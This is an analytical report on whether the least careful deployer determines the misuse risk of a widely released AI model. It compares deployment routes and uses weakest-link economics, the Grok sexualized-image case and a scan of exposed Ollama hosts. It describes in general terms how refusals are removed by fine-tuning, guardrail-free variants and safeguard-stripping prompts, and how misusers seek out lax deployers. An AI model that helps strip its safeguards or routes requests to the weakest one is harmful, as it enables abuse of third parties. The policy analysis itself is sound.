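# Does the Weakest Deployer Determine the Real-World Risk of a Widely Released AI Model?

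## How a released model reaches its users, and the claim to be tested

A widely released AI model is one that many organisations and people can run or build on. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and decides how to release it. A deployer is whoever runs the model or builds it into a product, and so decides which protections surround it. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT itself. A bank may also use a popular model to answer customers' questions, and a start-up may build the same model into a product that writes code, though neither helped train it.

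Some deployers check who their users are and watch for abuse, while others do neither. A common worry is that the least careful deployer determines how much harm the model does, since a person who wants help with a crime needs only one deployer that lets the request through. If so, a developer deciding whether to release a model should think more about the least careful deployer than the typical one.

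Whether the worry is justified depends a good deal on how the model gets from developer to user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes several deployers working on one model, in sequence or in parallel, with nobody having a complete picture. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each party can generally see and control only the component it manages.

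### Two kinds of safeguard

A model-level safeguard is a protection that the developer trains into the model, such as a tendency to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. It is part of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so every copy of the weights includes it. A service-level safeguard is a protection around the model, such as a filter on inputs or outputs, an identity check, a log of requests, or an account ban. These safeguards are separate software and office procedures that someone has to choose to run.

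Developers usually combine the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors around it. It also cautions that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

### Four routes to the user

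The shortest route from a model to its users is the developer's own app. The developer writes the standing instructions, runs the filters, sees the conversations and can close an account. It can also change the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

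Many products instead use a model through an API, which lets software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. A deployer that builds a product this way on someone else's model is an integrator. It writes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, lets integrators restrict Claude to their own line of business. They can also loosen some defaults, for example to allow violent scenes in fiction, as long as they stay within Anthropic's usage policies. By accepting those policies, they take responsibility for use on their platforms, though Anthropic notes that they often do not follow conversations as they happen.

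The developer can still monitor traffic that comes through an integrator. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Customers approved to keep their content out of the logs must ensure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. When an integrator's traffic repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI sends a warning, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the integrator's access to the model.

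How precisely a developer can target misuse depends on the integrator's cooperation. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that integrators attach a stable identifier to each end user's requests. Identifiers let it block one person, whereas without them, OpenAI warns, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access over suspicious cybersecurity activity. Even a block on one person works only if the integrator keeps that person from opening a new account. Anthropic also lets integrators decide whether to pass on user IDs, and advises them to consider requiring sign-up and suspending repeat offenders. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls such partners "a second line of defense", but some partners will provide that defense and others won't.

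A cloud platform puts another company between the developer and the customer. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, offers models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock. The customer still writes the instructions, but AWS does much of the monitoring. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days unless a customer has an exemption. AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag, and none of this material goes to Anthropic. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or fails to answer questions. Developers exert influence through their terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers make human review by AWS a condition of access, and Anthropic manages which customers qualify to use its models with no retention.

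These terms change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to let Anthropic receive and review their prompts and outputs, whereas data for all earlier models on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since replaced that arrangement with its own review. The terms also vary by host. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) records a 60-day tier of abuse monitoring on Google's Vertex AI platform for certain models, including Claude Fable. So different companies can monitor use of the same model under different rules, depending on where a customer buys it.

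Resellers add another layer between the developer and the user by selling on access to the model, with or without the developer's permission. Some intermediaries still let the developer tell users apart. For example, the gateway described in Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* can pass user identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so that they can penalize one user without affecting the rest of a customer's traffic. If an intermediary passes on no identifiers, all its users look to the developer like one large account.

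In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can run and alter them. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with two models, the smaller of which runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it could not add protections or revoke access after release, and that firms wanting the safeguards of its API would in some cases have to build their own. Larger open models cost more to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more. Many users therefore rent hardware or use a hosted version. A company that hosts the model can monitor requests and block accounts much as a developer can, but nobody can do this for a copy on a private machine.

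Nobody can recall the copies either. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, pointed out that open release has no "undo" function and that a developer cannot make users install a corrected version. Casper and colleagues contrasted OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the company reversed, with its release of gpt-oss-120b, which it has no way to withdraw. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

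| Route | Who sets instructions and filters | Who sees the traffic | Who can cut access off | Can the developer undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| API with an integrator on top | Integrator writes instructions and may add filters; developer keeps its own checks | Developer by default; integrator if it looks | Developer, for one user or the whole integrator; integrator, for its own users | Yes |
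| Cloud platform | Customer writes instructions; platform runs abuse checks, partly on the developer's terms | Platform; on Bedrock, not the developer | Platform | Yes, while the weights stay on hosted machines |
| Reseller | Reseller or its customer, on top of the developer's checks | Reseller; developer may see only the reseller's account | Reseller, for its customers; developer, for the reseller | Yes, while the weights stay on hosted machines |
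| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | No |

The model has its trained refusals at the start of every one of these routes. They last best where the weights stay on a provider's machines, unless the provider lets customers fine-tune the hosted model, which means training it further on their own data. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override guardrails even when the customer means no harm. The person running a downloaded copy can choose whether to keep the refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of open models as relatively easy to remove, and guardrail-free variants, altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests, already circulate.

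Service-level safeguards are less portable. They are all in place in the developer's own app, but partly optional behind an API. On a cloud platform, the host's version provides much of the protection. A downloaded copy has none unless whoever runs it adds them back. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that fifteen already rely on commercial technology, but that this readiness holds only with a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability. That limit matters here because this report's question is about uncooperative deployers.

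### The argument

Put as an argument, the claim about the weakest deployer has three premises.

1. Deployers of the same model differ widely in care.
2. People who intend harm can find and use the careless ones.
3. Care elsewhere does not make good what a careless deployer lets through.

These premises are supposed to imply that the weakest deployer sets the risk. Economists call this a weakest-link rule, under which total protection equals that of the least protected member.

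The first premise, that deployers differ in how much care they take, looks sound. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) found that those who modify other developers' models range from individuals to large corporations, are spread across the globe, and are growing in number. User identifiers and sign-up checks are optional on the API route, so it would be surprising if these developers all took the same care. But this variation doesn't show that the least careful developers cause most of the harm.

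The second premise concerns the mobile misuser, a person who intends harm and looks for the deployer most likely to allow it. Companies don't advertise that they leave their logs unread, so how easily such people can tell a careless deployer from a careful one is an empirical question.

Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise, because "elsewhere" includes the developer as well as other deployers. The premise is close to a truism for other deployers, since one deployer's filters do nothing about a request sent to another. But when a careless integrator passes on a dangerous request over an API, the model may still refuse it, and the developer's classifier may still catch it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks, such as an agent generating prohibited content, are better handled in the model than by asking every downstream firm to build overlapping safeguards. To the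 extent that this works, the weakest deployer sets the risk only for whatever gets past the developer's safeguards. The premise is much stronger for downloaded weights, where the developer can't step in after a deployer lets a request through.

Suppose all three hold. It still does not follow that shutting out or improving the weakest deployer would reduce harm. That policy conclusion needs a further premise:

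4. Harm prevented at a weak deployer does not simply reappear elsewhere.

Such reappearance is called displacement. Ansari cites an argument of this kind about open models, that restricting access to them without also governing the hardware merely moves the risk. Premise 4 is in tension with premise 2, because the more easily misusers move between deployers, the more likely they are to find the weakest one and to move to the next weakest when it closes. Anyone who uses the weakest-deployer claim to justify a crackdown has to hold either that misusers are mobile enough to reach the weakest deployer but not to move on when it closes, or that the remaining choices are markedly worse for them.

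### Accidents, and people who deploy for themselves

This all concerns deliberate misuse. Accidents, in which a deployer's own users suffer harm that nobody intended, work differently. Seger and colleagues treat malicious use separately from the spread of unresolved flaws in models. Williams and colleagues note that well-meaning users can cause accidental harm in high-risk settings when they know too little about the model. The users whom GPT-4o encouraged to harm themselves, for example, had not sought out a badly behaved chatbot.

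Deployers also affect the risk of accidents. Anthropic tells organisations whose products serve minors that its own technical measures are not infallible, that they must add safety features themselves, and that it will audit them periodically. But a child using a careless deployer's homework app did not choose it for the carelessness, so premise 2 has no counterpart for accidents. The harm stays with the app's own users and grows with their number. A reckless deployer with two hundred users may well hurt fewer people than a slightly careless one with fifty million. Premise 4 is easier to accept for accidents, because a child protected by a better filter has no reason to look for a worse one.

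The hard case is a person who downloads the weights and runs the model alone. One person can also be both deployer and user on an API, as Anthropic notes of a programmer who builds a Claude app for private use, but the developer's checks still apply there. A downloaded copy has only its trained refusals as a safeguard, and its owner can have those removed. Someone who misuses a model this way does not need to find a careless deployer. The first three premises then hold almost automatically, but the claim is no longer much use as a claim about deployers, since no standard of care will bind someone who deploys a model to do harm. The amount of harm depends on what the model can do and on whether another model would have served that person as well. The developer can influence either only before it publishes the weights.

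## When the least careful deployer sets the total, and when it does not

The weakest-link rule comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is a benefit, such as flood protection, that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists had usually treated a group's protection as the sum of its members' contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer worked out what changes if protection equals the smallest or the largest contribution instead.

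Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* describes Hirshleifer's example of a case where the smallest contribution sets the total. On an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke. When the sea tops the lowest stretch, it floods the whole island, so building any higher than that stretch is wasted effort.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to computer systems and explains them with city walls. Under the sum rule, a city has one wall, and its strength depends on the builders' combined effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height and only its lowest point counts. Under the best-shot rule, the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

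Many real systems mix these rules, as Varian notes, and AI deployment seems to be one of them. A misuser who can choose between deployers will pick the one with the weakest safeguards. But when an integrator uses the model through the developer's API, the developer's safeguards back up the integrator's, and the strongest safeguard provides most of the protection.

### Who makes the effort

The three rules give people very different reasons to take care. In Varian's model, each party chooses and pays for its own effort. More effort makes the system more likely to work, with diminishing returns, and everyone benefits if it does. Suppose one company, acting alone, would find ten hours of safety work a week worth paying for, and another only four.

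Under the sum rule, the more motivated company does all ten hours and the other does nothing, because those ten hours already give it more protection than it would have provided on its own. Economists call this free riding. The best-shot rule gives the same result. Under the weakest-link rule, the more motivated company gains nothing by going beyond the other's four hours, so the least motivated party sets the level for everyone and both companies stop at four.

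Free riding isn't worthwhile under the weakest-link rule, because a company that does less lowers its own protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory on people in a laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

This cooperation is fragile. Four hours each is stable, but so is two hours each, or none, because neither company gains by changing its hours alone. Varian thinks the companies will probably settle on four, since both prefer it. But *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* describes an "overwhelming inability" to reach the best outcome in earlier experiments, especially in larger groups. In the paper's own experiments, participants did much better once they could choose whom to interact with. They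 excluded people who made little effort, those people responded by making more, and welfare was about 50% higher than without that choice.

A larger group is also more likely to include a weak member. Varian shows that when the cost of care differs between parties, adding parties makes a system more reliable under the sum rule but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, where any newcomer might be the one with the highest cost. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) makes a similar point with probabilities. If each deployer independently has a 1% chance of taking no care at all, the chance that at least one takes none is about 10% among ten deployers, 63% among a hundred and over 99.99% among a thousand. A developer whose model has thousands of deployers should assume that some are careless, even if it trusts nearly all of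 them.

The wall in Varian's example protects the people who build it, while a deployer's safeguards mostly protect others. If a fraudster uses a careless company's chatbot, the victims are usually strangers to that company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes the same problem among developers: one that restricts a dangerous capability puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. A deployer that loses nothing when its safeguards fail has little reason to spend money on them under any of the three rules, so the encouraging laboratory results probably don't apply to deployers.

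A careless deployer may lose its access to the model. Grossklags and colleagues describe a "weakest-target" game, in which attackers compromise only the least protected player and leave the others unharmed. This is closer to an integrator's position, since OpenAI cuts off the integrator whose traffic looks dangerous and not its competitors. Each player then wants to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, and in the basic version of the game no fixed set of choices is stable. This incentive does little to protect the public, because a harmful request still goes through at whichever deployer is least careful.

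The appropriate remedy also depends on the rule. Varian finds that under the sum rule, a fine should fall on whoever can prevent failures most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, a court has to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls short of it.

A safety standard that applies to only one party can backfire when the developer and the deployer both work on the same product. In the economic model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak standard that applies only to companies adapting an AI model for a particular use can leave the product less safe than no standard. Regulating the developer as well can avoid this.

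### From safety to risk

If overall safety is only as good as the least safe deployer's, then overall risk equals the highest risk at any one deployer. Suppose three deployers stop 99%, 95% and 40% of harmful requests. A misuser who can choose among them will use the third and succeed 60% of the time, which is the highest failure rate of the three.

*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member, while the attackers are as strong as their best. In equilibrium only one attacker makes any effort, and it is sometimes not one of those with the most to gain. Misusers could save effort in the same way, since once one person finds a careless deployer and posts its name online, the others don't have to search.

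### A model with three deployers

Not every misuser looks for the least careful deployer, and the total depends heavily on how many do. A simple model, built for this report with made-up numbers, shows how much the total can change.

Misusers make N attempts to get harmful help from an AI model. Deployer i has a share wᵢ of the traffic and lets through a share qᵢ of harmful attempts. A share m of misusers are mobile and go straight to the deployer with the highest qᵢ. The rest stay with whichever deployer they already use, so their attempts spread out in proportion to traffic. The expected number of successes, H, is:

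H = N × [(1 − m) × Σ wᵢqᵢ + m × max qᵢ]

The sum-rule term, Σ wᵢqᵢ, is the average failure rate weighted by traffic. The weakest-link term, max qᵢ, is the failure rate of the least careful deployer. The value of m determines how much each term counts.

Take 100 attempts and three deployers: a large careful one, a medium one, and a small one that lets most things through.

| Deployer | Share of traffic | Harmful attempts let through | Successes if no misusers are mobile | Successes if 10% are mobile | Successes if all are mobile |
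|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Medium | 9% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Small | 1% | 60% | 0.60 | 6.54 | 60 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.95 | 7.76 | 60 |

If nobody is mobile, the large deployer causes the most harm despite being the most careful, and the total is about two successes. If everybody is mobile, the total is 60, and nothing the other two deployers do changes it.

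In the middle case, where only 10% of misusers are mobile, total harm is about four times what it is when none are, and the deployer with 1% of the traffic causes about 84% of it. Halving that deployer's failures would cut the total by 42%, while halving the large deployer's would cut it by only about 5%, compared with 23% if no misusers were mobile.

In this example, the small deployer causes half of all the harm once slightly more than 1% of misusers are mobile. That result depends on how many harmful attempts the small deployer lets through. If it let through 10% instead of 60%, it would cause a little under half the harm even with 10% of misusers mobile. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether real harm is this concentrated.

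The formula also assumes that mobile misusers have perfect knowledge. If only half of them find the small deployer and the other half behave like everyone else, the effect is the same as halving m, and the total falls from 7.8 to about 4.9. On the other hand, it assumes that everyone gives up after one refusal. When there are only a few deployers, misusers can make up for a lack of information by trying them all. A misuser who knows nothing about the three deployers but tries each in turn gets through at least once 62% of the time.

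A safeguard that covers every deployer can lower the total harm while leaving each deployer's share the same. Suppose the developer adds a classifier that catches nine in ten of the harmful requests that each deployer would have let through. With 10% of misusers mobile, the total falls from 7.8 to 0.78, and the small deployer still causes 84% of it. So the weakest deployer can cause most of the harm even when the total is small. A real classifier would probably help less, because requests that get past one filter are more likely to get past another.

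### Accidents and catastrophes

Accidents follow the sum rule, so a large, careful deployer can cause more harm in total than a small, careless one. A deployer with 100 million users and one accidental harm per million users causes 100 harms. One with 50,000 users and one harm per thousand causes 50, although it is a thousand times more dangerous to each user. Halving the larger deployer's accident rate would prevent as many harms as shutting down the smaller deployer.

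Some people worry less about the number of harms than about a single catastrophe, for which one success would be enough. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Ten attempts through a careless deployer that lets 60% through give a 99.99% chance of at least one success, while a thousand attempts through a careful deployer that lets 0.001% through give a chance of about 1%. Reaching 99.99% through the careful deployer would take more than 900,000 attempts. Once the careless deployer has made a success almost certain, improving the careful one barely lowers the overall chance of a success.

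The weakest deployer doesn't always determine catastrophic risk. When success is very unlikely, the formula is close to k × q, the number of attempts times the success rate, so the deployers' contributions to the risk roughly add up, as they do for accidents. A thousand attempts with a one-in-a-million chance are about as dangerous as a million attempts with a one-in-a-billion chance. The weakest deployer contributes most of the risk only if its failure rate is high enough to offset its fewer attempts, or if misusers move to it.

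The attempts may not be independent either. Getting an answer from a model is only one step towards a catastrophe, and someone who lacks the laboratory skill to use the first answer will probably fail with the next nine as well. The 99.99% is then the chance of getting the answer, and the chance of catastrophe could be far lower.

### What the weakest-link rule needs

For deliberate misuse, the least careful deployer comes close to setting the total when five conditions hold:

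- Misusers are mobile. A person who only ever uses the chatbot that came with their phone isn't, however bad their intentions.
- They can tell which deployers are careless, or find out by trying.
- Access is cheap. Identity checks, contracts and high prices all put some people off.
- The careless deployer has room for them. In the three-deployer example, harmful attempts at the small deployer rise from one to about eleven when 10% of misusers are mobile, which could run into a usage limit or attract the developer's attention.
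- It offers an equally capable model. A careless deployer that runs only a small, old version is a poor substitute for a careful one that runs the best.

If any of these conditions fails, total harm moves back towards the sum rule. Internet crime suggests that information and cost can matter a great deal. Herley (2016) observes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most internet users ignore most security precautions yet are not regularly harmed, which would be hard to explain if attackers always found the weakest target.

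Herley's explanation is that criminals who want money need an attack's average gain to exceed its average cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The criminal then needs a visible feature that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. So most of the people whom a criminal could profitably attack are never harmed.

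*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the account holder's dog. This would occasionally work, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attack would earn. An attacker who targets people in bulk therefore faces something closer to the sum of everyone's defences than to the weakest one.

This is only partly reassuring about AI, because the misuser is looking for a tool, which is easy to test by sending it a request. The misuser also needs only one careless deployer and can return to it repeatedly, whereas a fraudster needs a steady supply of new victims. If one deployer in a hundred is careless and each takes ten minutes to test, a random search takes about 17 hours on average. That might deter somebody acting on impulse, but a criminal gang could easily spare the time.

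Herley's other point, that access is not the same as money, applies better to AI models. Thieves can steal bank passwords cheaply, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers. To keep the money, thieves need "money mules", people who pass it on in a form the bank can't reverse, and the supply of mules limits how much they can steal. A careless deployer that helps thieves write better phishing emails may therefore not add much to their takings. A success in the three-deployer model is a harmful answer, and how much harm it does depends on whether lacking that answer was what held the misuser back.

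Herley, however, limits the argument to crime for profit. Somebody who wants to kill people doesn't need the attack to pay for itself, and may keep searching long after a fraudster would have given up. The effort of searching therefore protects least in some of the cases that people worry about most. Even so, effort is a burden for everyone. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if effort is a greater burden, relative to what is at stake, for the attacker than for the defender.

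Potential victims can also protect themselves. Brooks points out that a worried inhabitant of Anarchia can build a dyke around their own land, including the inland side, and ignore what the neighbour does. In Brooks's two-person version of the island, this means walling five sides in total instead of the four a shared dyke needs, but a low stretch in the neighbour's dyke no longer floods everybody. Similarly, a bank can add checks on unusual payments, and a software company can fix flaws in its products, without knowing which deployer might help an attacker. These defences reduce the harm from every deployer's failures, including the weakest deployer's.

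Weak members can matter even when nobody seeks them out. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 50 ransomware gangs and 5,000 organisations. The gangs came across organisations at random and attacked only when they expected to profit. When organisations chose their own security spending, they lost everything in all 100 runs. The gangs got rich on the weak organisations, which gave them the money to attack the strong ones.

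In a simulation by Hastings and Sethumadhavan, requiring every organisation to spend at least 1% of its resources on security each round did not save the organisations. Requiring 2% did, because defences became good enough to make attacks unaffordable before the gangs had grown. Hastings and Sethumadhavan count this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game, since they had not built a weakest-link rule into the simulation, but they say the simulation is not strictly realistic.

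The mechanism may matter less for AI. It would require misusers to gain something from a careless deployer that helps them get past a careful one. A gang could spend its earnings on a larger operation, but money may not help much against a good classifier.

### Attackers who keep looking

So far the weakest deployer has stayed the same. In practice, the developer may improve it or cut it off, after which a different deployer is the weakest. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, describe this pattern in internet crime. Criminals who run botnets, networks of hijacked computers, concentrate on the most irresponsible internet providers and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. (Whether AI misuse moves in the same way is the subject of a later section.)

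Böhme and Moore modeled a defender who faces such attackers. The defender has an asset worth $1 million and can pay to block each of 25 possible threats to it. In every round, the attacker picks the cheapest threat that is still open and attacks if it is profitable. Each attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker knows exactly what every attack would cost, but the defender has only estimates and so may be wrong about which threat is the weakest link.

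If the defender's estimates are perfect, the best plan is to block 11 threats at the start, and no attacks follow. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has to choose all protections at the start blocks 12 threats and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add protections later blocks only nine at first and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but wastes less money on the wrong threats and gets a return on security spending of 52.8% instead of 31.2%.

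With high uncertainty the difference is much greater. The defender who has to choose everything at the start blocks nothing and suffers an attack in every round. The one who can react blocks seven threats at first, lets the attacker reveal the other weak points, and suffers attacks in 15.7% of rounds. Böhme and Moore conclude that some successful attacks may be a side effect of a sensible strategy rather than a sign of incompetence.

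A developer that offers a model through an API is in a somewhat similar position. It can't know in advance which of thousands of integrators will be the weakest, and inspecting them all closely would be expensive. It may do better to set some basic requirements, watch for misuse, and act against the integrators where it appears. OpenAI's practice of warning an integrator about dangerous traffic and then cutting it off fits this approach.

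The comparison has limits. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, but most of the harm from AI misuse falls on others. They acknowledge that public policy may have to address that wider harm. Their defender also finds out about every attack, whereas a developer may never learn that a careless integrator helped somebody commit a crime.

Most importantly, their defender survives each attack and gets another turn. It can be reasonable to lose $25,000 to learn where the weak point is, but not to suffer a catastrophe. A developer about to publish a model's weights is like the defender who has to choose everything at the start, except that the developer can still decide not to release them.

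## Whether harm is concentrated in a few deployers

The three-deployer example used made-up numbers, and real figures for harm by deployer are scarce. The most detailed come from the winter of 2025–26, when people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs.

### Counting the Grok images

xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users could ask the account to alter a photo, and it posted the result for everyone to see. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests took off. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, against 311,762 in the nine days before. For The New York Times, they ran 525,000 of the January images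 through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over about eleven days from December 29. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the Center's estimates that 3,002,712 of the 4.6 million images were sexualized and that 23,338 of those probably showed children. With a sample this large, the first estimate is accurate to within about 1%, provided that the AI tool sorted the images correctly. The second is based on only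 101 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

Neither figure is a count of victims. The Center's definition of a sexualized image included a photorealistic picture of someone in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the prompts. The Center therefore could not distinguish an altered photo of a real woman from a picture of somebody who doesn't exist, or tell whether anyone had consented. Estimates of the share also differ. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images, compared with the Center's 65%.

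However, these counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. According to Indicator, people also made sexual images, including images of children, with the standalone Grok app.

In a 24-hour analysis comparing Grok with other services, deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok's account was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). That figure could mean 79 each or 79 altogether, though heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the combined figure. Grok produced about 94% of the images across the six services if the others averaged 79 each, or about 99% if they averaged 79 altogether.

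### Carelessness and reach

Grok was careless by the standards of its main rivals. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for sexualized images of people after X announced new limits, often explaining that the subject had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, according to Malwarebytes. The Independent reported that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or near-identical requests they received from the reporters. These results are especially useful because they measure how often a service allows harmful requests, regardless of how many people use it.

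But Grok was probably not the least careful deployer. A website built to undress people in photos presumably refuses very few requests to do so, and nearly everything it makes is harmful. The Center estimated that about a third of Grok's images weren't sexualized. So the share of images that were harmful was probably higher at the five sites in Oh's comparison than at Grok. Those sites produced far fewer sexualized images because far fewer people used them.

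Events before and after the peak support the same conclusion. The number of images Grok posted rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. But xAI had released an update for making suggestive material in early November, according to The Star's (2026) reprint of the Bloomberg article, so its safeguards were probably lax well before the increase. The main change at the end of December seems to have been publicity, though the count for the earlier period includes images of every kind, so it can't be used to tell how many sexualized ones Grok was already making. On January 8, X limited image-making through Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features, without changing what Grok would make for them, and the number of images fell significantly.

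Researchers told Fortune that the scale was unprecedented because Grok had a built-in way to distribute its images on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. Internal documents reportedly show that its safety team had two or three people for most of that year.

So reach multiplied by carelessness explains the harm better than carelessness alone.

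In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexually explicit AI-made images and videos that people posted on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026, or about 590 a day. Most came from open models that users can run without any safety filter. By contrast, the Center's estimate for Grok works out at about 270,000 a day.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Cui and colleagues studied a single board and counted only explicit material, which is generally worse than a bikini picture. Still, the gap is more than 400-fold, which suggests that many people who will undress somebody in a picture when a familiar app makes it easy do not seek out the tool with the fewest safeguards. In the three-deployer model's terms, most of them were not very mobile. However, people who join a social media trend may be a poor guide to how people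 planning a serious crime would behave.

In this case, xAI trained the model, ran the service and owned the network that spread the images. The usual worry about weak deployers is that a responsible developer will lose control of its model to a reckless customer, but here the careless deployer was the developer itself, so vetting customers would not have helped. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok.

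The case also can't show whether harm follows the weakest-link rule or the sum rule. Grok was both unusually careless for a mainstream service and unusually large, so we would expect it to cause a great deal of harm under either rule.

### Exposed computers running the same models

The first premise of the weakest-deployer argument concerns deployers of the same model, but Grok and ChatGPT run on different models. The Grok case includes one closer comparison. In mid-January, X stopped its Grok account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, while Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

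SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* covers far more deployers. Security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama can be reached only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Strangers can then often use the model without logging in, while the owner pays for the electricity.

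Over 293 days, the scan found 175,108 of these hosts in 130 countries. The three most common model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, ranked in the same order by every count the researchers used. At least 201 hosts were running standard prompts that remove safeguards, which is direct evidence that deployers of the same few model families differ in how much protection they keep. These hosts are only about 0.1% of the total, but they are enough for a misuser who is willing to search. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers saw only the prompts that hosts revealed when queried.

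The scan also found that hosts appearing more than 100 times made up 13% of all hosts but nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once and contributed less than 1% of observations.

An observation here is a record of finding a host on the internet, so a computer that is always on will be observed many times even if no stranger ever sends it a request. The scan measures exposure, not how much anyone used these models or what they used them for, so it doesn't show that 13% of deployers cause 76% of the harm. SentinelLABS argues that most of the security risk lies with the persistent hosts, because attackers want computers that stay available. This is plausible, but the scan didn't count attacks, so it can't be used to test the claim.

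Similarly, some of the 201 hosts without safeguards may belong to criminals and others to hobbyists tired of refusals, but a scan doesn't show which are which. Even finding out who runs a host can be difficult. SentinelLABS could not determine what kind of network 16% to 19% of the hosts were on, depending on the method.

### Gun dealers and crime guns

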